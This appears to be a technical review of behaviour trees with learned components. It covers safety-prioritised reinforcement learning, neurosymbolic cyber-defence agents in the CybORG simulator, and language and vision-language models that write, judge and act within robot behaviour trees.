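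In the task with the unsafe area, the monolithic policy behaved in line with its reward. It lost one point for each step before reaching the goal and another for each step in the unsafe area. Suppose the safe route takes 60 steps and the short one takes 40, ten of them in the unsafe area. The policy then loses 60 points on the safe route and 50 on the short one. A larger penalty for being unsafe would make the safe route score better, but Rietz and colleagues found that large penalties made training less stable. The tree's structure gives safety priority, so nobody has to find a penalty of the right size.

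The warehouse task is the kind people build trees for, and the monolithic policy never learned it within the project's computing limits. This is a practical advantage for the tree, but its source is unclear. Each leaf was trained in an environment and with a reward designed for its own subtask. A monolithic policy might also have got further with stage-by-stage training and a reward tree.

There is also a case against imposing any structure, because the designer of a tree decides where one skill ends and the next begins, and training can only find the best behaviour within that division. For example, an agent has to fetch an object from the next room, which has two doors. The lower door is 3 steps away and the upper one 7, but the object is 11 steps from the lower door and 2 from the upper one. A leaf trained to leave the room quickly takes the lower door, for a total of 14 steps instead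 of 9. Using the next leaf's value function corrects this mistake, but it cannot correct a boundary that the best behaviour would cross several times, or a hand-written leaf that is slow.

Masks can also keep an agent from finding a better solution, as Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge. In the gripper task with two targets, the reward tree sometimes achieved a higher success rate without masks than with them, though the difference was small and within the variation between training runs. It would probably be larger if the designer had misjudged which actions a subtask needs, for instance by forbidding the gripper to push a block that it could not grasp.

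Pereira and Engel see dividing a task by hand as a way to use expert knowledge, though they note that researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning usually see it as a problem to overcome. How much a loss in performance counts against the division depends on why the designer made it. A rule that keeps a robot out of an unsafe area is meant to exclude the fastest route if that route crosses the area. A boundary two and a half box widths from a box is only a guess about how to organise the work, and comparison with a monolithic policy trained on the same task is a good way to measure how much that guess reduces performance.

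## Simulated network defence with a learned tree and learned leaves

In most of the training experiments, people designed the tree and an algorithm trained only the leaves. In 2024, Potteiger and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the shape of the tree, for an agent that defends a simulated computer network. They call the result an evolving behaviour tree (EBT), their general name for a behaviour tree with learned components. Despite the name, the tree's shape doesn't change while the agent runs. The work is part of a project sponsored by the US National Security Agency. According to Vanderbilt University's *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-defense*, the project aims to develop ways to learn, assure and evaluate such trees.

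### The network and the penalties

The group used CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator for training attacking and defending agents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that use CybORG. In the second challenge, the defender protects a company network of 13 machines in three subnets. The first subnet has five non-critical user computers. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine that hosts the defender. The third has three operational computers and the operational server, which runs a service the company depends on.

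The attacker starts on a user computer and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt its service. Both sides take one action per step. The defender can monitor network connections, analyse a machine's files, remove malicious software, restore a machine to a known safe state, set up a decoy service that raises an alert if the attacker tries to use it, or do nothing. The defender observes 52 bits, four per machine, which describe the activity on each machine and how deeply the attacker seems to have compromised it. It never sees the attacker's actions.

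The defender can only lose points:

| Event | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Attacker has access to a user or operational computer | −0.1 for each |
| Attacker has access to an enterprise or operational server | −1 for each |
| Defender restores a machine | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational service | −10 |

One of the user computers does not count toward the score. The defender loses a point for restoring a machine, because doing so interrupts the people who use it. Without this penalty, a defender could do well by restoring machines constantly.

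The challenge includes two attackers that follow fixed strategies. B_line uses the network's layout to go straight to the operational server, while Meander takes over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Potteiger and colleagues added a third, RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and changes to B_line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. It represents an intruder who explores the network first and then goes straight to the target.

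### Searching for a tree in a cheaper game

Genetic programming, the evolutionary method that mutates trees and swaps subtrees between them, has to score thousands of candidates, so each trial run needs to be fast. Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Behavior Trees with Genetic Programming in Unpredictable Environments*, evolved a tree for a robot that carries a cube from one table to another. The search took more than a month on a powerful gaming computer when they ran it in a detailed physics simulator. It took a few minutes when they replaced the simulator with a simple state machine that kept only the possible outcomes of each action, and the resulting trees also solved the task in the detailed simulator. A tree decides only which action comes next, so the search can ignore the physics as long as each action succeeds or fails in much the same way in both.

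In their search, each generation had 30 trees. A mutation changed, added or deleted a node. The algorithm chose which trees survived by repeatedly comparing two and keeping the better one. This preserves some mediocre trees that happen to be compared with worse ones, and their subtrees may be useful later. The group also banned pointless structures, such as two identical Conditions next to each other. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) reports that genetic programming has beaten manual designs in several studies, although tests in video games are still more common than tests on robots. Such searches typically need constraints to be efficient, and constraints that suit one task may not suit another.

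Potteiger and colleagues invented a game called Cyber-Firefighter to simulate network defence. A fire spreads through a random network of ten nodes, starting from a fixed node. A node next to a fully burning node becomes fully burning after four steps. At each step the defender can place a drone on a node to make it visible, activate a drone to see the surrounding nodes too, or put fire retardant on a visible node that is not yet fully burning. These three actions stand for setting up decoys, analysing the network and cleaning machines.

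The score, or fitness, of a tree x is

F(x) = c_v |I| − c_l |x| − c_f Σₜ Bₜ,

where |I| is the number of visible nodes in the network, |x| is the number of nodes in the tree, and Bₜ is the number of fully burning nodes at step t. The three coefficients set the weight of each term. If all of them were 1, a tree of 12 nodes that made eight network nodes visible and let one node burn for 20 steps would score 8 − 12 − 20 = −24. The middle term counteracts bloat, which *Learning of Behavior Trees for Autonomous Agents* (2015) had already noted as a problem. The starting node burns from the beginning, so even a perfect defender loses some points for fire.

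The group ran five trials of 200 generations. Each trial started with 16 trees and a simple hand-made one. The best tree the search found scored −19.45, the same as a tree designed by an expert, though the task was small enough for an expert to solve by hand.

The designers also helped the search considerably by giving it a hand-made tree that already contained the branch for selecting a defence strategy. The algorithm included this tree in every generation and favoured it for mutation and crossover. The search therefore did not discover this branch, which mattered most in the later tests. Cyber-Firefighter could not have shown the branch's value anyway, because the fire always spreads by the same rule, whereas RedSwitch changes its behaviour partway through.

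### Two defence policies and a recogniser

In the second stage, the group moved to CybORG and trained the networks that make the decisions. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train one policy against B_line and another against Meander. Each policy is a network with a single layer of 64 neurons, trained for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The group reduced the defender's 145 possible actions to 52 useful ones.

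The policies follow the design of CardiffUni, the agent that won the challenge. CardiffUni also has one policy per attacker. It identifies the attacker from the first few steps and then keeps the matching policy for the rest of the episode. This works against B_line and Meander, but RedSwitch changes its behaviour after CardiffUni has selected a policy.

The group therefore trained a third network to recognise the attacker's strategy throughout the episode. It is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes inputs in order and retains information from earlier ones. It takes the last five observations and labels them as Meander or B_line. The group trained it on 100,000 observations, using the correct labels from the simulator.

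### One tick of the finished tree

The third stage connected the networks to the tree. In simplified form, the result is:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── NotSelectStrategy?    (the recogniser)
│   └── SelectStrategy!
├── GetMetaAction!            (the current defence policy)
└── nodes that carry out one of:
    GetAnalysisAction!, GetDetectorAction!, GetMitigateAction!
```

Suppose the attacker changed from Meander to B_line a few steps ago, and the defender is still using its policy against Meander. CybORG writes the latest observation to the blackboard, and the tick reaches the NotSelectStrategy? Condition. The recogniser now labels the last five observations as B_line, so the Condition returns Failure. The Fallback ticks SelectStrategy!, which switches to the policy against B_line and returns Success.

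The tick moves on to GetMetaAction!, which runs the new policy on the observation. Suppose the policy chooses to restore an enterprise server. The remaining nodes check the type of action, skip analysis and decoys, and run GetMitigateAction!, which writes the restore command to the blackboard. CybORG then carries out the command, with a penalty of one point. If the policy had chosen a decoy, a fixed rule inside GetDetectorAction! would have picked the type of decoy for the machine.

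Two of the tree's decisions therefore depend on neural networks. NotSelectStrategy? is a learned Condition, so if the recogniser misses the change, the defender keeps using the wrong policy. The policy's output then determines which operation runs. The tree ensures that the defender reconsiders its strategy before every action.

This design makes little use of a behaviour tree's ability to interrupt an action. The tree completes one pass per simulator step and produces one action, so no action is still running when the next tick begins. On a real network, restoring a server takes time, and the agent might have to decide whether to abandon one restore for a more urgent one.

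### What the 39% measures

The group ran three defenders against RedSwitch for 1,000 episodes each:

| Defender | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, which keeps its first choice of policy | −32.03 |
| EBT with the learned recogniser | −19.56 |
| EBT told by the simulator when the attacker switches | −17.84 |

The recogniser reduced the average loss by 39%, or 12.47 points. This is equivalent to slightly more than one step of disrupted service, or about 12 steps of access to one server. The recogniser achieved 88% of the improvement that came from perfect knowledge of the switch, so with these two policies a flawless recogniser would gain only another 1.72 points on average.

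This is good evidence that a defender should be able to change its policy during an attack, but not that the tree helps, because CardiffUni had no way to switch after its first choice. Potteiger and colleagues also describe all three defenders as solutions "in our BT structure", and if all three ran inside the same tree, the tree cannot explain the difference between them.

Testing the tree's contribution would require a comparison with an equally adaptive defender that has no tree. The simplest, which the group did not test, would combine the same recogniser and policies with an ordinary if-statement. It would probably score about the same, since it would choose nearly the same actions. A more interesting comparison, also not tested, would be with a single recurrent network trained against all three attackers, which could learn when to change its behaviour.

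The EBT performed slightly worse than the original CardiffUni agent against attackers that never switch. The group attributes this to the "minimal overhead" of running the tree. That explanation is hard to accept if overhead means computing time, because the simulator waits for both sides to choose an action before each step. Small differences between the trained policies, or in how the tree picks decoys, seem more likely causes.

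The recogniser also had a fairly easy test, because the attacker always switched once, in the same direction, between two strategies that the defender had trained against. An intruder who switched back or did something new would be a harder test. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024), the group added a monitor that looks for such unfamiliar situations.

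All these results are averages, which can hide rare but serious failures. The table method from model checking cannot easily rule these out, because a 52-bit observation has about 4.5 quadrillion possible values. Only a small fraction of them occur in the simulator, so a table restricted to reachable observations might be feasible, but someone would first have to prove that it included all of them.

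### What an operator can see

Potteiger and colleagues also claim that the EBT "precisely explains" what happens in each episode. Their evidence is that the PyTrees library can draw the tree while it runs, so an operator can see when the defender changes strategy or sets up a decoy. They did not test whether this display helps operators understand the agent better or notice its mistakes sooner.

The strategy branch is probably the most useful part of the display, because it shows how the agent currently classifies the attacker. An operator who knows from other evidence that the attacker is still exploring can immediately see a premature switch to the B_line policy. The operator can't see which of the last five observations caused the switch, since that depends on the recogniser's weights.

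The other branches explain less. GetMitigateAction! runs because the policy chose to restore or clean a machine, so seeing that it is active tells an operator little beyond the action itself, which an ordinary log would also record. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) illustrates what can be learned from such logs by counting how often defenders and attackers took each type of action over 9,000 episodes. A fair test of the tree's explanations would give one group of operators the tree and another a log that included the current strategy, then compare how well the two groups predicted the agent's next move or spotted a fault.

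### Working out what the attacker did

The recogniser identifies only the attacker's general strategy. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) tried to infer each of the attacker's actions. Their method uses the observations before and after a step and the defender's action in between, so it reconstructs what the attacker has just done, although the group calls this prediction.

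Two networks first train together. One takes the earlier and later observations and the defender's action, and produces a short list of numbers called a latent action. The other predicts the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and the latent action. It can do this well only if the latent action captures the attacker's contribution to the change. A third network learns to reproduce the latent actions, and a fourth translates them into a type of action, a subnet and a machine.

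The first three networks need only data that a defender could collect. The fourth needs examples labelled with the attacker's true actions. The group modified the simulator to provide these labels for training, and acknowledges that a defender could not observe them. On a real network, the labels might come from exercises in which a hired team plays the attacker.

The group trained separate models for B_line and Meander on 10,000 steps each, then tested them in 100 episodes per attacker. RedSwitch was not part of the training.

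| Attacker | Later observation predicted correctly | Attacker's action identified, by machine | Attacker's action identified, by subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_line | 99.93% | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 94.96% | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| RedSwitch | 95.03% | 83.83% | 95.85% |

B_line is easy to predict because it behaves almost the same way every time. Meander chooses its targets more randomly, and the model gets the machine wrong in about two steps out of nine. A defender could reasonably use these predictions to decide which subnet to watch, but if it used them to decide which machines to restore, it would often interrupt the wrong user. The model's subnet accuracy is lowest against RedSwitch. Samaddar and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar states the network passes through for a few steps after the switch, which is when a defender most needs accurate information.

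The models are new leaves in the EBT. A new Condition checks that there are two observations to compare, and the strategy branch determines which model to use. If no model matches the strategy, another leaf records the data for later analysis. The older leaves stay in place, which is modest evidence of modularity, but the people who made the change already knew the tree well. Having outsiders extend it would be a better test.

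In the same study, the quality of the defence depended heavily on the attacker. Over 10,000 steps, Meander had full control of some machine in 82 steps, RedSwitch in 724 and B_line in 903. Engineers can use the inferred actions to see what led to the attacker gaining control. The defender does not yet use them to choose its own actions, and the group leaves that for future work. The accuracy figures therefore do not show whether inference improves the defence.

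### Adapting to an attacker with new capabilities

A recogniser with two labels can't identify a third strategy. In their 2026 study of adaptation, Potteiger and colleagues gave the simulated attacker two new capabilities, disrupting services and making intrusions harder to notice. Monitoring detects an ordinary intrusion 95% of the time but a stealthy one only 10%.

Nobody knew in advance how an attacker would best use these capabilities, so the group first trained attackers against existing defenders, using a reward tree like the one for the key-and-door tasks. They then retrained a defender against the learned attacker, mixing in episodes against B_line and Meander so that it would stay effective against them.

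The defender they retrained, KEEP, contains no behaviour tree. It uses a graph neural network, which takes the connections between machines into account. The table gives its average reward over 1,000 episodes per test. Before retraining, KEEP scored −14.9 against B_line and −16.8 against Meander.

| New capabilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B_line, after | Meander, after |
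|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Disruption | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both capabilities, the learned attacker disrupted the operational service in 63% of steps before KEEP was retrained and in almost none afterwards. The group calls the performance loss against the old attackers marginal. The loss is small compared with a gain of several hundred points, but in the stealth case the penalty against B_line rose by two-thirds. The old attackers still never disrupted the service.

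The retrained defender faced the same learned attacker in testing as in training. A real intruder would look for weaknesses in the retrained defender, so a more demanding experiment would be to train a new attacker against it and repeat the cycle several times.

One result also changes how the 2024 scores look. B_line and Meander never disrupted the operational service against CardiffUni, the winning agent, but a learned attacker with no new capabilities disrupted it in 66% of steps. The agent was therefore good at stopping two particular opponents, and its score did not indicate how badly it would do against a third. The EBT's policies have the same design and were trained against the same two opponents, so they may well have the same weakness, but the group did not test them in this study.

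They also left CardiffUni out of the retraining, because its hand-written rule for choosing between policies would have needed significant changes. The EBT also has separate policies and a component that chooses between them. Because it is modular, one could in principle adapt it by training a third policy against the new attacker, adding it to SelectStrategy!, and retraining the recogniser with a third label. The two existing policies would not change, so they could not get worse, although the new recogniser might select them at the wrong time. Comparing this with retraining a single network would be one of the most direct tests of whether trees help in network defence. The 2026 experiment instead shows that a defender without a tree can adapt well.

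### Tests outside the simulator

An emulator is a more realistic test than CybORG's simulation because it runs real software on a network of virtual machines. *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-Defense* (Koutsoukos, January 2025) presented first results from an emulation testbed built under CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The defender sends its chosen action to a server, which carries it out on the right machine.

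In one episode of 50 steps, the emulated network behaved in ways that had never occurred in the simulator's training data. For example, after the defender analysed a user computer, its observation changed to one that had never followed that action in training. Koutsoukos also found that the defender recovered an average of 92% of compromised machines in the emulator and 58% in the simulator, over four episodes in each, but he marked these figures as work in progress. The defender may do better on the more realistic network, but four episodes in each are too few to establish that, and a difference in how the attacker behaves on the two systems could produce the same gap.

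A later progress report from Vanderbilt University describes continuing tests on both systems but gives no results. The 2024 and 2026 papers contain no emulator score to compare with −19.56, and Samaddar and colleagues list validation on realistic emulated networks as future work.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) notes that most work with network defence simulators never tests agents outside them, often because the simulators are too abstract for an agent to transfer. The project trains defenders in a simulator and then evaluates them on a virtual network with both attackers and neutral users.

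*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulator and reality into two parts: how faithfully the environment reproduces a network, and how well the task represents the defender's real job. An agent can score highly by exploiting quirks of a simple simulator, then behave unpredictably elsewhere. Unrealistic attackers and users add to the problem. CAGE scoring, for instance, accounts for legitimate users only through the one-point penalty for a restore. On a real network, an employee who suddenly opens connections to several servers might look much like an attacker changing strategy, and the recogniser would have to distinguish the two.

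## Experiments with language and vision-language models in trees

The networks in the CybORG defender are small, and the group trained each of them for one job. Engineers can also use foundation models with trees. These are very large networks, trained on broad collections of text, images or robot data, that can do many jobs. They can have three roles. As an *author*, a language model writes the tree before the robot starts. As a *judge*, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, answers a question inside a Condition, such as whether a cup is empty. As a *policy*, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movement inside an Action.

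A model that writes the tree finishes before the robot moves, so a person or a program can inspect the tree first. A model used as a judge or a policy produces its output during the run, from images that nobody has seen before.

### From an instruction to a tree

Someone who writes a tree by hand has to know which skills the robot has, which parameters they take and how a failure travels up through the control nodes. Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, use a language model to write trees for people who know none of this. Their pipeline has five steps:

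1. The language model requests a *contract* from the robot's software. The contract lists the robot's skills with their parameters, the permitted control nodes and, optionally, templates for common patterns.
2. The model writes a tree in a fixed text format.
3. A program on the robot checks that the text forms a tree, that the tree uses only permitted nodes and listed skills, and that every parameter has the right type.
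4. If the check fails, the program returns a specific error message and the model tries again, up to five times.
5. The robot runs the first tree that passes.

One template is for searching. The robot tries each location in turn, picks up the object if it is there, and otherwise moves on. The model only has to fill in the object and the locations.

The list of skills matters because language models can invent plausible skills that the robot doesn't have. BTGenBot, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, learned from about 600 trees from real robot projects, but its training examples did not list the available actions. In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) compared it with its successor, which has one billion parameters and learned from 5,204 trees, each paired with a list of actions. The successor used only the robot's available actions in every task, while BTGenBot did so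 in only 33 of 52.

Another design from 2024, by Fu Li and colleagues, had separate modules for interpreting the goal, planning, verifying the plan and building the tree. According to Salfity and colleagues, Li's group did not deploy it on a real or simulated robot.

Some pipelines also run the tree in a simulator and have the model correct it before the robot receives it. The model can keep repairing the tree during the real run. In BTGenBot-2, if a leaf fails and no Fallback or retry in the tree can handle it, the software prompts the model for a new subtree, which goes through the same format check as the original.

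### Valid trees that fail

Salfity and colleagues tested two language models on 110 tasks in PyRoboSim, a simulator in which a robot fetches household objects. The models were Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, and Gemma4:31b, a much smaller one that runs on a local computer.

| Model | Templates | Tasks with a valid tree | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 110 | 101 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 110 | 106 |
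| Gemma4:31b | No | 105 | 55 |
| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 101 | 91 |

Without templates, nearly half of Gemma's valid trees failed. In 37 cases, the run stopped with an error or timed out, usually because of a logical mistake such as grasping an object while already holding one. In another 13, the tree ran to the end but the robot did not do what the user asked.

Most of Gemma's failures were in tasks that need a Fallback. One such task was to look for bread in the pantry and then the fridge, and put it on the table if it was there. Gemma completed none of the 12 Fallback tasks without templates and seven with them. A person had written the Fallback in the template, so the improvement is partly that person's work. Templates didn't help in a further test of 14 tasks on a real wheeled robot, and results in some categories were slightly better without them.

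Error messages helped less than one might expect. Gemma's first attempt produced no valid tree in 24 of its 220 trials, and later attempts fixed only ten of these. Sonnet's first attempt failed in two trials, and later attempts fixed both.

The group also gave the models ten requests that the robot had no skills for, and counted declining to write a tree as a success. Sonnet declined seven both in the simulator and on the real robot, while Gemma declined five in the simulator and seven on the real robot. In most of the other cases, the model wrote a valid tree for a similar task. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it might send the robot to the elevator to wait. The format check accepts such a tree because it compares the tree only with the contract, not with the request.

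Izzo and colleagues ran a separate comparison on 52 navigation and manipulation tasks in a more detailed simulator. Each model received the task and the list of actions, either alone or with one example of a finished tree. "Error recovery" means the format check and the replacement of failed subtrees.

| Model | Completed, no example | Completed, one example |
|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 with error recovery | 47 | 51 |
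| BTGenBot-2 | 44 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with error recovery | 40 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 37 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34 | 44 |
| BTGenBot (2024) | 30 | 37 |

The first-place result is impressive for such a small model, especially one that can run on the robot itself. But its developers had trained it on thousands of trees in exactly the required format, and they also designed the benchmark. A single example raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 34 tasks to 44, which suggests that much of its trouble was with the format. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the ranking may no longer hold.

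Three experts also judged whether each tree matched its task description. When GPT-5 Thinking was given no example, they approved its trees for 45 of the 52 tasks, but only 37 runs succeeded. If they judged the same trees that were run, at least eight trees failed even though most of the experts had approved them. With the 2024 BTGenBot, they approved 24 trees, but 30 reached the goal. Some failures may have come from the robot's skills rather than the tree, but reading a tree is still not a reliable way to predict whether it will work.

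Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Salfity and colleagues count a task without a valid tree as a failure, whereas *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) evaluates task success only for trees that have passed the format checks.

### A vision-language model as a Condition

Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, used GPT-4o both to write the behaviour tree and to evaluate Conditions in it during the run. GPT-4o writes these Conditions in plain English, such as "cup contains liquid". When the tick reaches one, the software sends its text to GPT-4o with a picture from the robot's camera. GPT-4o answers yes or no and gives a one-sentence reason.

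The group tested this on a robot that clears cups from a café table. If a cup contains liquid, the robot has to empty it into a bucket before throwing it away. Each of the ten runs used one cup of coffee and one empty cup. Both cups ended up in the bin every time, but in two runs GPT-4o mistook a coffee stain in the empty cup for liquid, and the robot tried to empty that cup too.

That mistake is harmless, but the opposite one would put a full cup of coffee in the bin. This never happened, but only ten full cups were tested, so the true rate could still be as high as about 25%. A newer model might well recognise the stain, but that would not settle how much liquid counts. In one of the group's example pictures, GPT-4o detected some liquid at the bottom of a cup and answered no, because the amount was not significant. Anyone can read "cup contains liquid" in the diagram, but the threshold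 is somewhere in the model's weights, unlike the 20% threshold in BatteryOK?.

Delay is another difficulty, because a Condition cannot return Running while a large model produces its answer. Wake and colleagues do not report how long GPT-4o took. Their tree queries the model about the liquid once, between two actions, so a slow answer only makes the robot wait. A slow answer would not work for a Condition that must interrupt an action, such as one that detects people in the robot's path.

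An engineer can keep the tree ticking during the delay by splitting the Condition into an Action and an ordinary Condition. The Action sends the picture, returns Running until the answer arrives, and writes the answer to the blackboard, where the Condition reads it. But the answer describes the scene when the camera took the picture, so if someone refills the cup a second later, the robot will throw away a full cup.

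Calling the large model less often also saves time. The inspection agent in *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (2024) first runs an object detector. If the detector finds objects, the tree calls a vision-language model to judge whether they need maintenance. Otherwise, the tree treats the scene as clean. An object that the detector misses therefore never reaches the better model.

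### Robot policies as leaves

Many VLAs have no output that indicates the task is finished, so they keep producing movements until something stops them. A leaf that runs one therefore needs another way to set its status. *Autonomous Long-Horizon Whole-body Task* describes a humanoid robot whose behaviour tree starts and stops GR00T N1.7, a VLA, and handles safety checks and exceptions.

The most detailed experiment is by Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Execution*. A robot with two arms has to put fruit into a blender, close the lid, and switch the blender on and off. (The fruit was plastic or similar, and the blender had no power.) A language model wrote the tree after asking the user questions, such as how many pieces of fruit to use. For each strawberry, the tree has a branch like this:

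```
Fallback
├── Retry (up to 3 attempts)
│   └── Sequence
│       ├── InsertStrawberry!      (a VLA, for up to 20 seconds)
│       └── StrawberryInBlender?   (a vision-language model)
└── InformStaff!
```

The VLA, π0.5, moves the arms for up to 20 seconds. A vision-language model then checks whether the strawberry is in the blender, using pictures from before and after the movement. If it outputs no, the Sequence fails and the Retry node, a Decorator, restarts it. After three failures, the Fallback ticks InformStaff!, which calls a person.

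The group compared π0.5 with Diffusion Policy, another method that learns movements from demonstrations. They tested each action ten times:

| Action | Diffusion Policy, one per action | π0.5, trained on fruit only | π0.5, trained on all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert strawberry | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Insert banana | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Insert kiwi | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Close lid | 7 | – | 0 |
| Switch on | 10 | – | 1 |
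| Switch off | 10 | – | 2 |

Because every leaf has the same interface, the group could use π0.5 for the fruit and Diffusion Policy for the blender. The robot completed the whole task, recovering from several failed grasps. The group reports no measured success rate for complete runs, but estimates it at 34% from the rates in the table. The same calculation without retries gives 1 or 2%.

Retries cannot fully make up for a weak policy. Three attempts raise the success rate for a strawberry from 30% to 66%, and six would raise it to 88%. If the user asks for six strawberries, the estimate for the whole task falls to 6%. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but all three may fail if the strawberry is in a position that π0.5 cannot handle. The strawberry leaf was the weakest even though the group had recorded more demonstrations for it than for any other action. *Behavior-Skill*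 (2026), a benchmark for VLAs on long household tasks, likewise finds that a few skills, mainly contact-heavy ones, cause most of the difficulty.

The estimate is still useful because the tree's structure makes it possible to calculate it in advance. The robot could call a person before starting a task that will probably fail.

Suzuki and colleagues did not measure how often the vision-language model misjudged the result. If it wrongly reports failure, the robot wastes an attempt and might add an extra strawberry, but if it wrongly reports success, the tree continues without the strawberry and nothing corrects the mistake. Suzuki and colleagues therefore recommend returning Failure when the model is unsure.

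That is sensible for "strawberry in blender" but not for every Condition. In the café, the cup goes in the bin if "cup contains liquid" returns Failure, so the cautious answer is Success. The designer has to decide this for each Condition, because a behaviour tree has no status for "don't know". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that learned components report explicitly when they are uncertain. In a behaviour tree, the model could write "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the blackboard, and a separate branch could handle "unknown" by taking another picture or asking a person.

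A physical test can sometimes replace the judge. In *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026), the leaf that closes the gripper returns Success only if the gripper meets resistance. The test is quick and needs no image, but it can't tell a strawberry from a kiwi. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) instead predicts failure from the VLA's internal features and then starts a simple recovery controller.

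### Gains over the policy alone

Suzuki and colleagues did not run π0.5 on the whole task without the tree. The version trained on all actions did badly, but they still tested it one action at a time, so the table shows the benefit of training separate policies, not the benefit of the tree. The closest comparisons come from systems that divide up a task without a behaviour tree.

*LiLo-VLA* (2026) uses a conventional motion planner to bring the arm to each object and learned policies to handle it. It succeeded in 69% of simulated tasks on average, compared with 28% for π0.5 alone. The gap depended heavily on the order of the steps:

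| Tasks | LiLo-VLA | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the same order as in training | 78% | 83% |
| Steps in a new order | 85% | 0% |
| Very long tasks | 44% | 0% |

When the order changed, π0.5 often repeated the sequence it had learned instead of following the new instruction. A behaviour tree should prevent this kind of mistake, because the tree sets the order and gives the policy one step at a time. But LiLo-VLA also has different policies and a motion planner, so the division into steps may not explain the whole difference.

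*ReCoVLA* (2026) isolates the value of recovery better, because it compares the same π0.5 policy with and without recovery. A vision-language model describes what has gone wrong, and the system selects a matching recovery policy. In simulation, this raised the study's two average scores from 0.37 to 0.67 and from 0.56 to 0.83. If the description is incomplete or mentions an object that the system can't identify, the system does not attempt recovery. A tree could use the same rule in its recovery branches to prevent such descriptions from triggering unsuitable movements.

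The benefit of putting a planner above a policy depends partly on how the system's parts are designed. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) varied several of these parts, including the rule for deciding when a policy should stop. A system with well-chosen parts did better than both a VLA alone and a naive combination of a planner and a VLA.

### Checking a tree that nobody has reviewed

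Engineers can review a tree carefully once if they use it for years, but they can't do this when a language model writes a new one for each request. Even the same request can produce very different trees. Suzuki and colleagues asked a language model three times to write a tree for making a cocktail, with a person answering its questions. They measured the differences by counting how many nodes one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one tree into another. The average difference was 0.80 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. They had set the model to vary its output, and a stricter setting would probably give more similar trees. Still, approving one of these trees would give little assurance about the next, so every new tree has to be checked automatically.

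The format check is the easiest to automate, but half of Gemma's tasks without templates still failed after it. *Real2Sim via Active Perception* calls the tree a "deterministic safety filter" against the language model's mistakes, because a failed action can trigger recovery or stop the robot. The tree can only filter out mistakes that make a leaf fail. If the model writes a tree that fetches the wrong object, every leaf may succeed.

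A simulator trial can catch that mistake, but only in the situations it includes. If the bread is always in the pantry, the robot never runs the branch that searches the fridge. Salfity and colleagues therefore also used simulated homes in which the object was missing.

Model checking covers every branch. With Serbinowska and colleagues' tool BehaVerify, an engineer could describe most of the environment once for each robot and add general rules, such as never grasping while the gripper is full. A checker could then have rejected some of Gemma's faulty trees before they ran. None of the experiments above with trees written by a language model included this step. The nearest example so far is the reward trees of Potteiger and colleagues, which the language model repairs using the solver's counterexamples.

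The goal is harder to check because it changes with each request, so a person or a program has to turn each request into a formula. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used language models to translate plans and their expected behaviour into a form that a model checker can compare. On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 classified plans as correct or incorrect with an F1 score of 96.3%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors found, or the equivalent for correct plans.) The plans were ordinary text, not behaviour trees. A model that misunderstands the request could also write a wrong tree and a matching wrong formula. Using different models for the two might reduce this risk, though they could still make the same mistake.

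Even with a correct formula, the check assumes that the tree's leaves do what they are supposed to do. *CABTO* (2026) distinguishes an action's intended effect from its actual effect under the policy that carries it out. InsertStrawberry! is intended to put a strawberry in the blender, but it failed to do so in seven of ten trials. A realistic model would allow the leaf to fail at any attempt and the judge to be wrong. No checker could then prove that the robot will always make the smoothie. If the judge were reliable, the checker could prove that the robot either makes the smoothie or calls a person, which may be enough.

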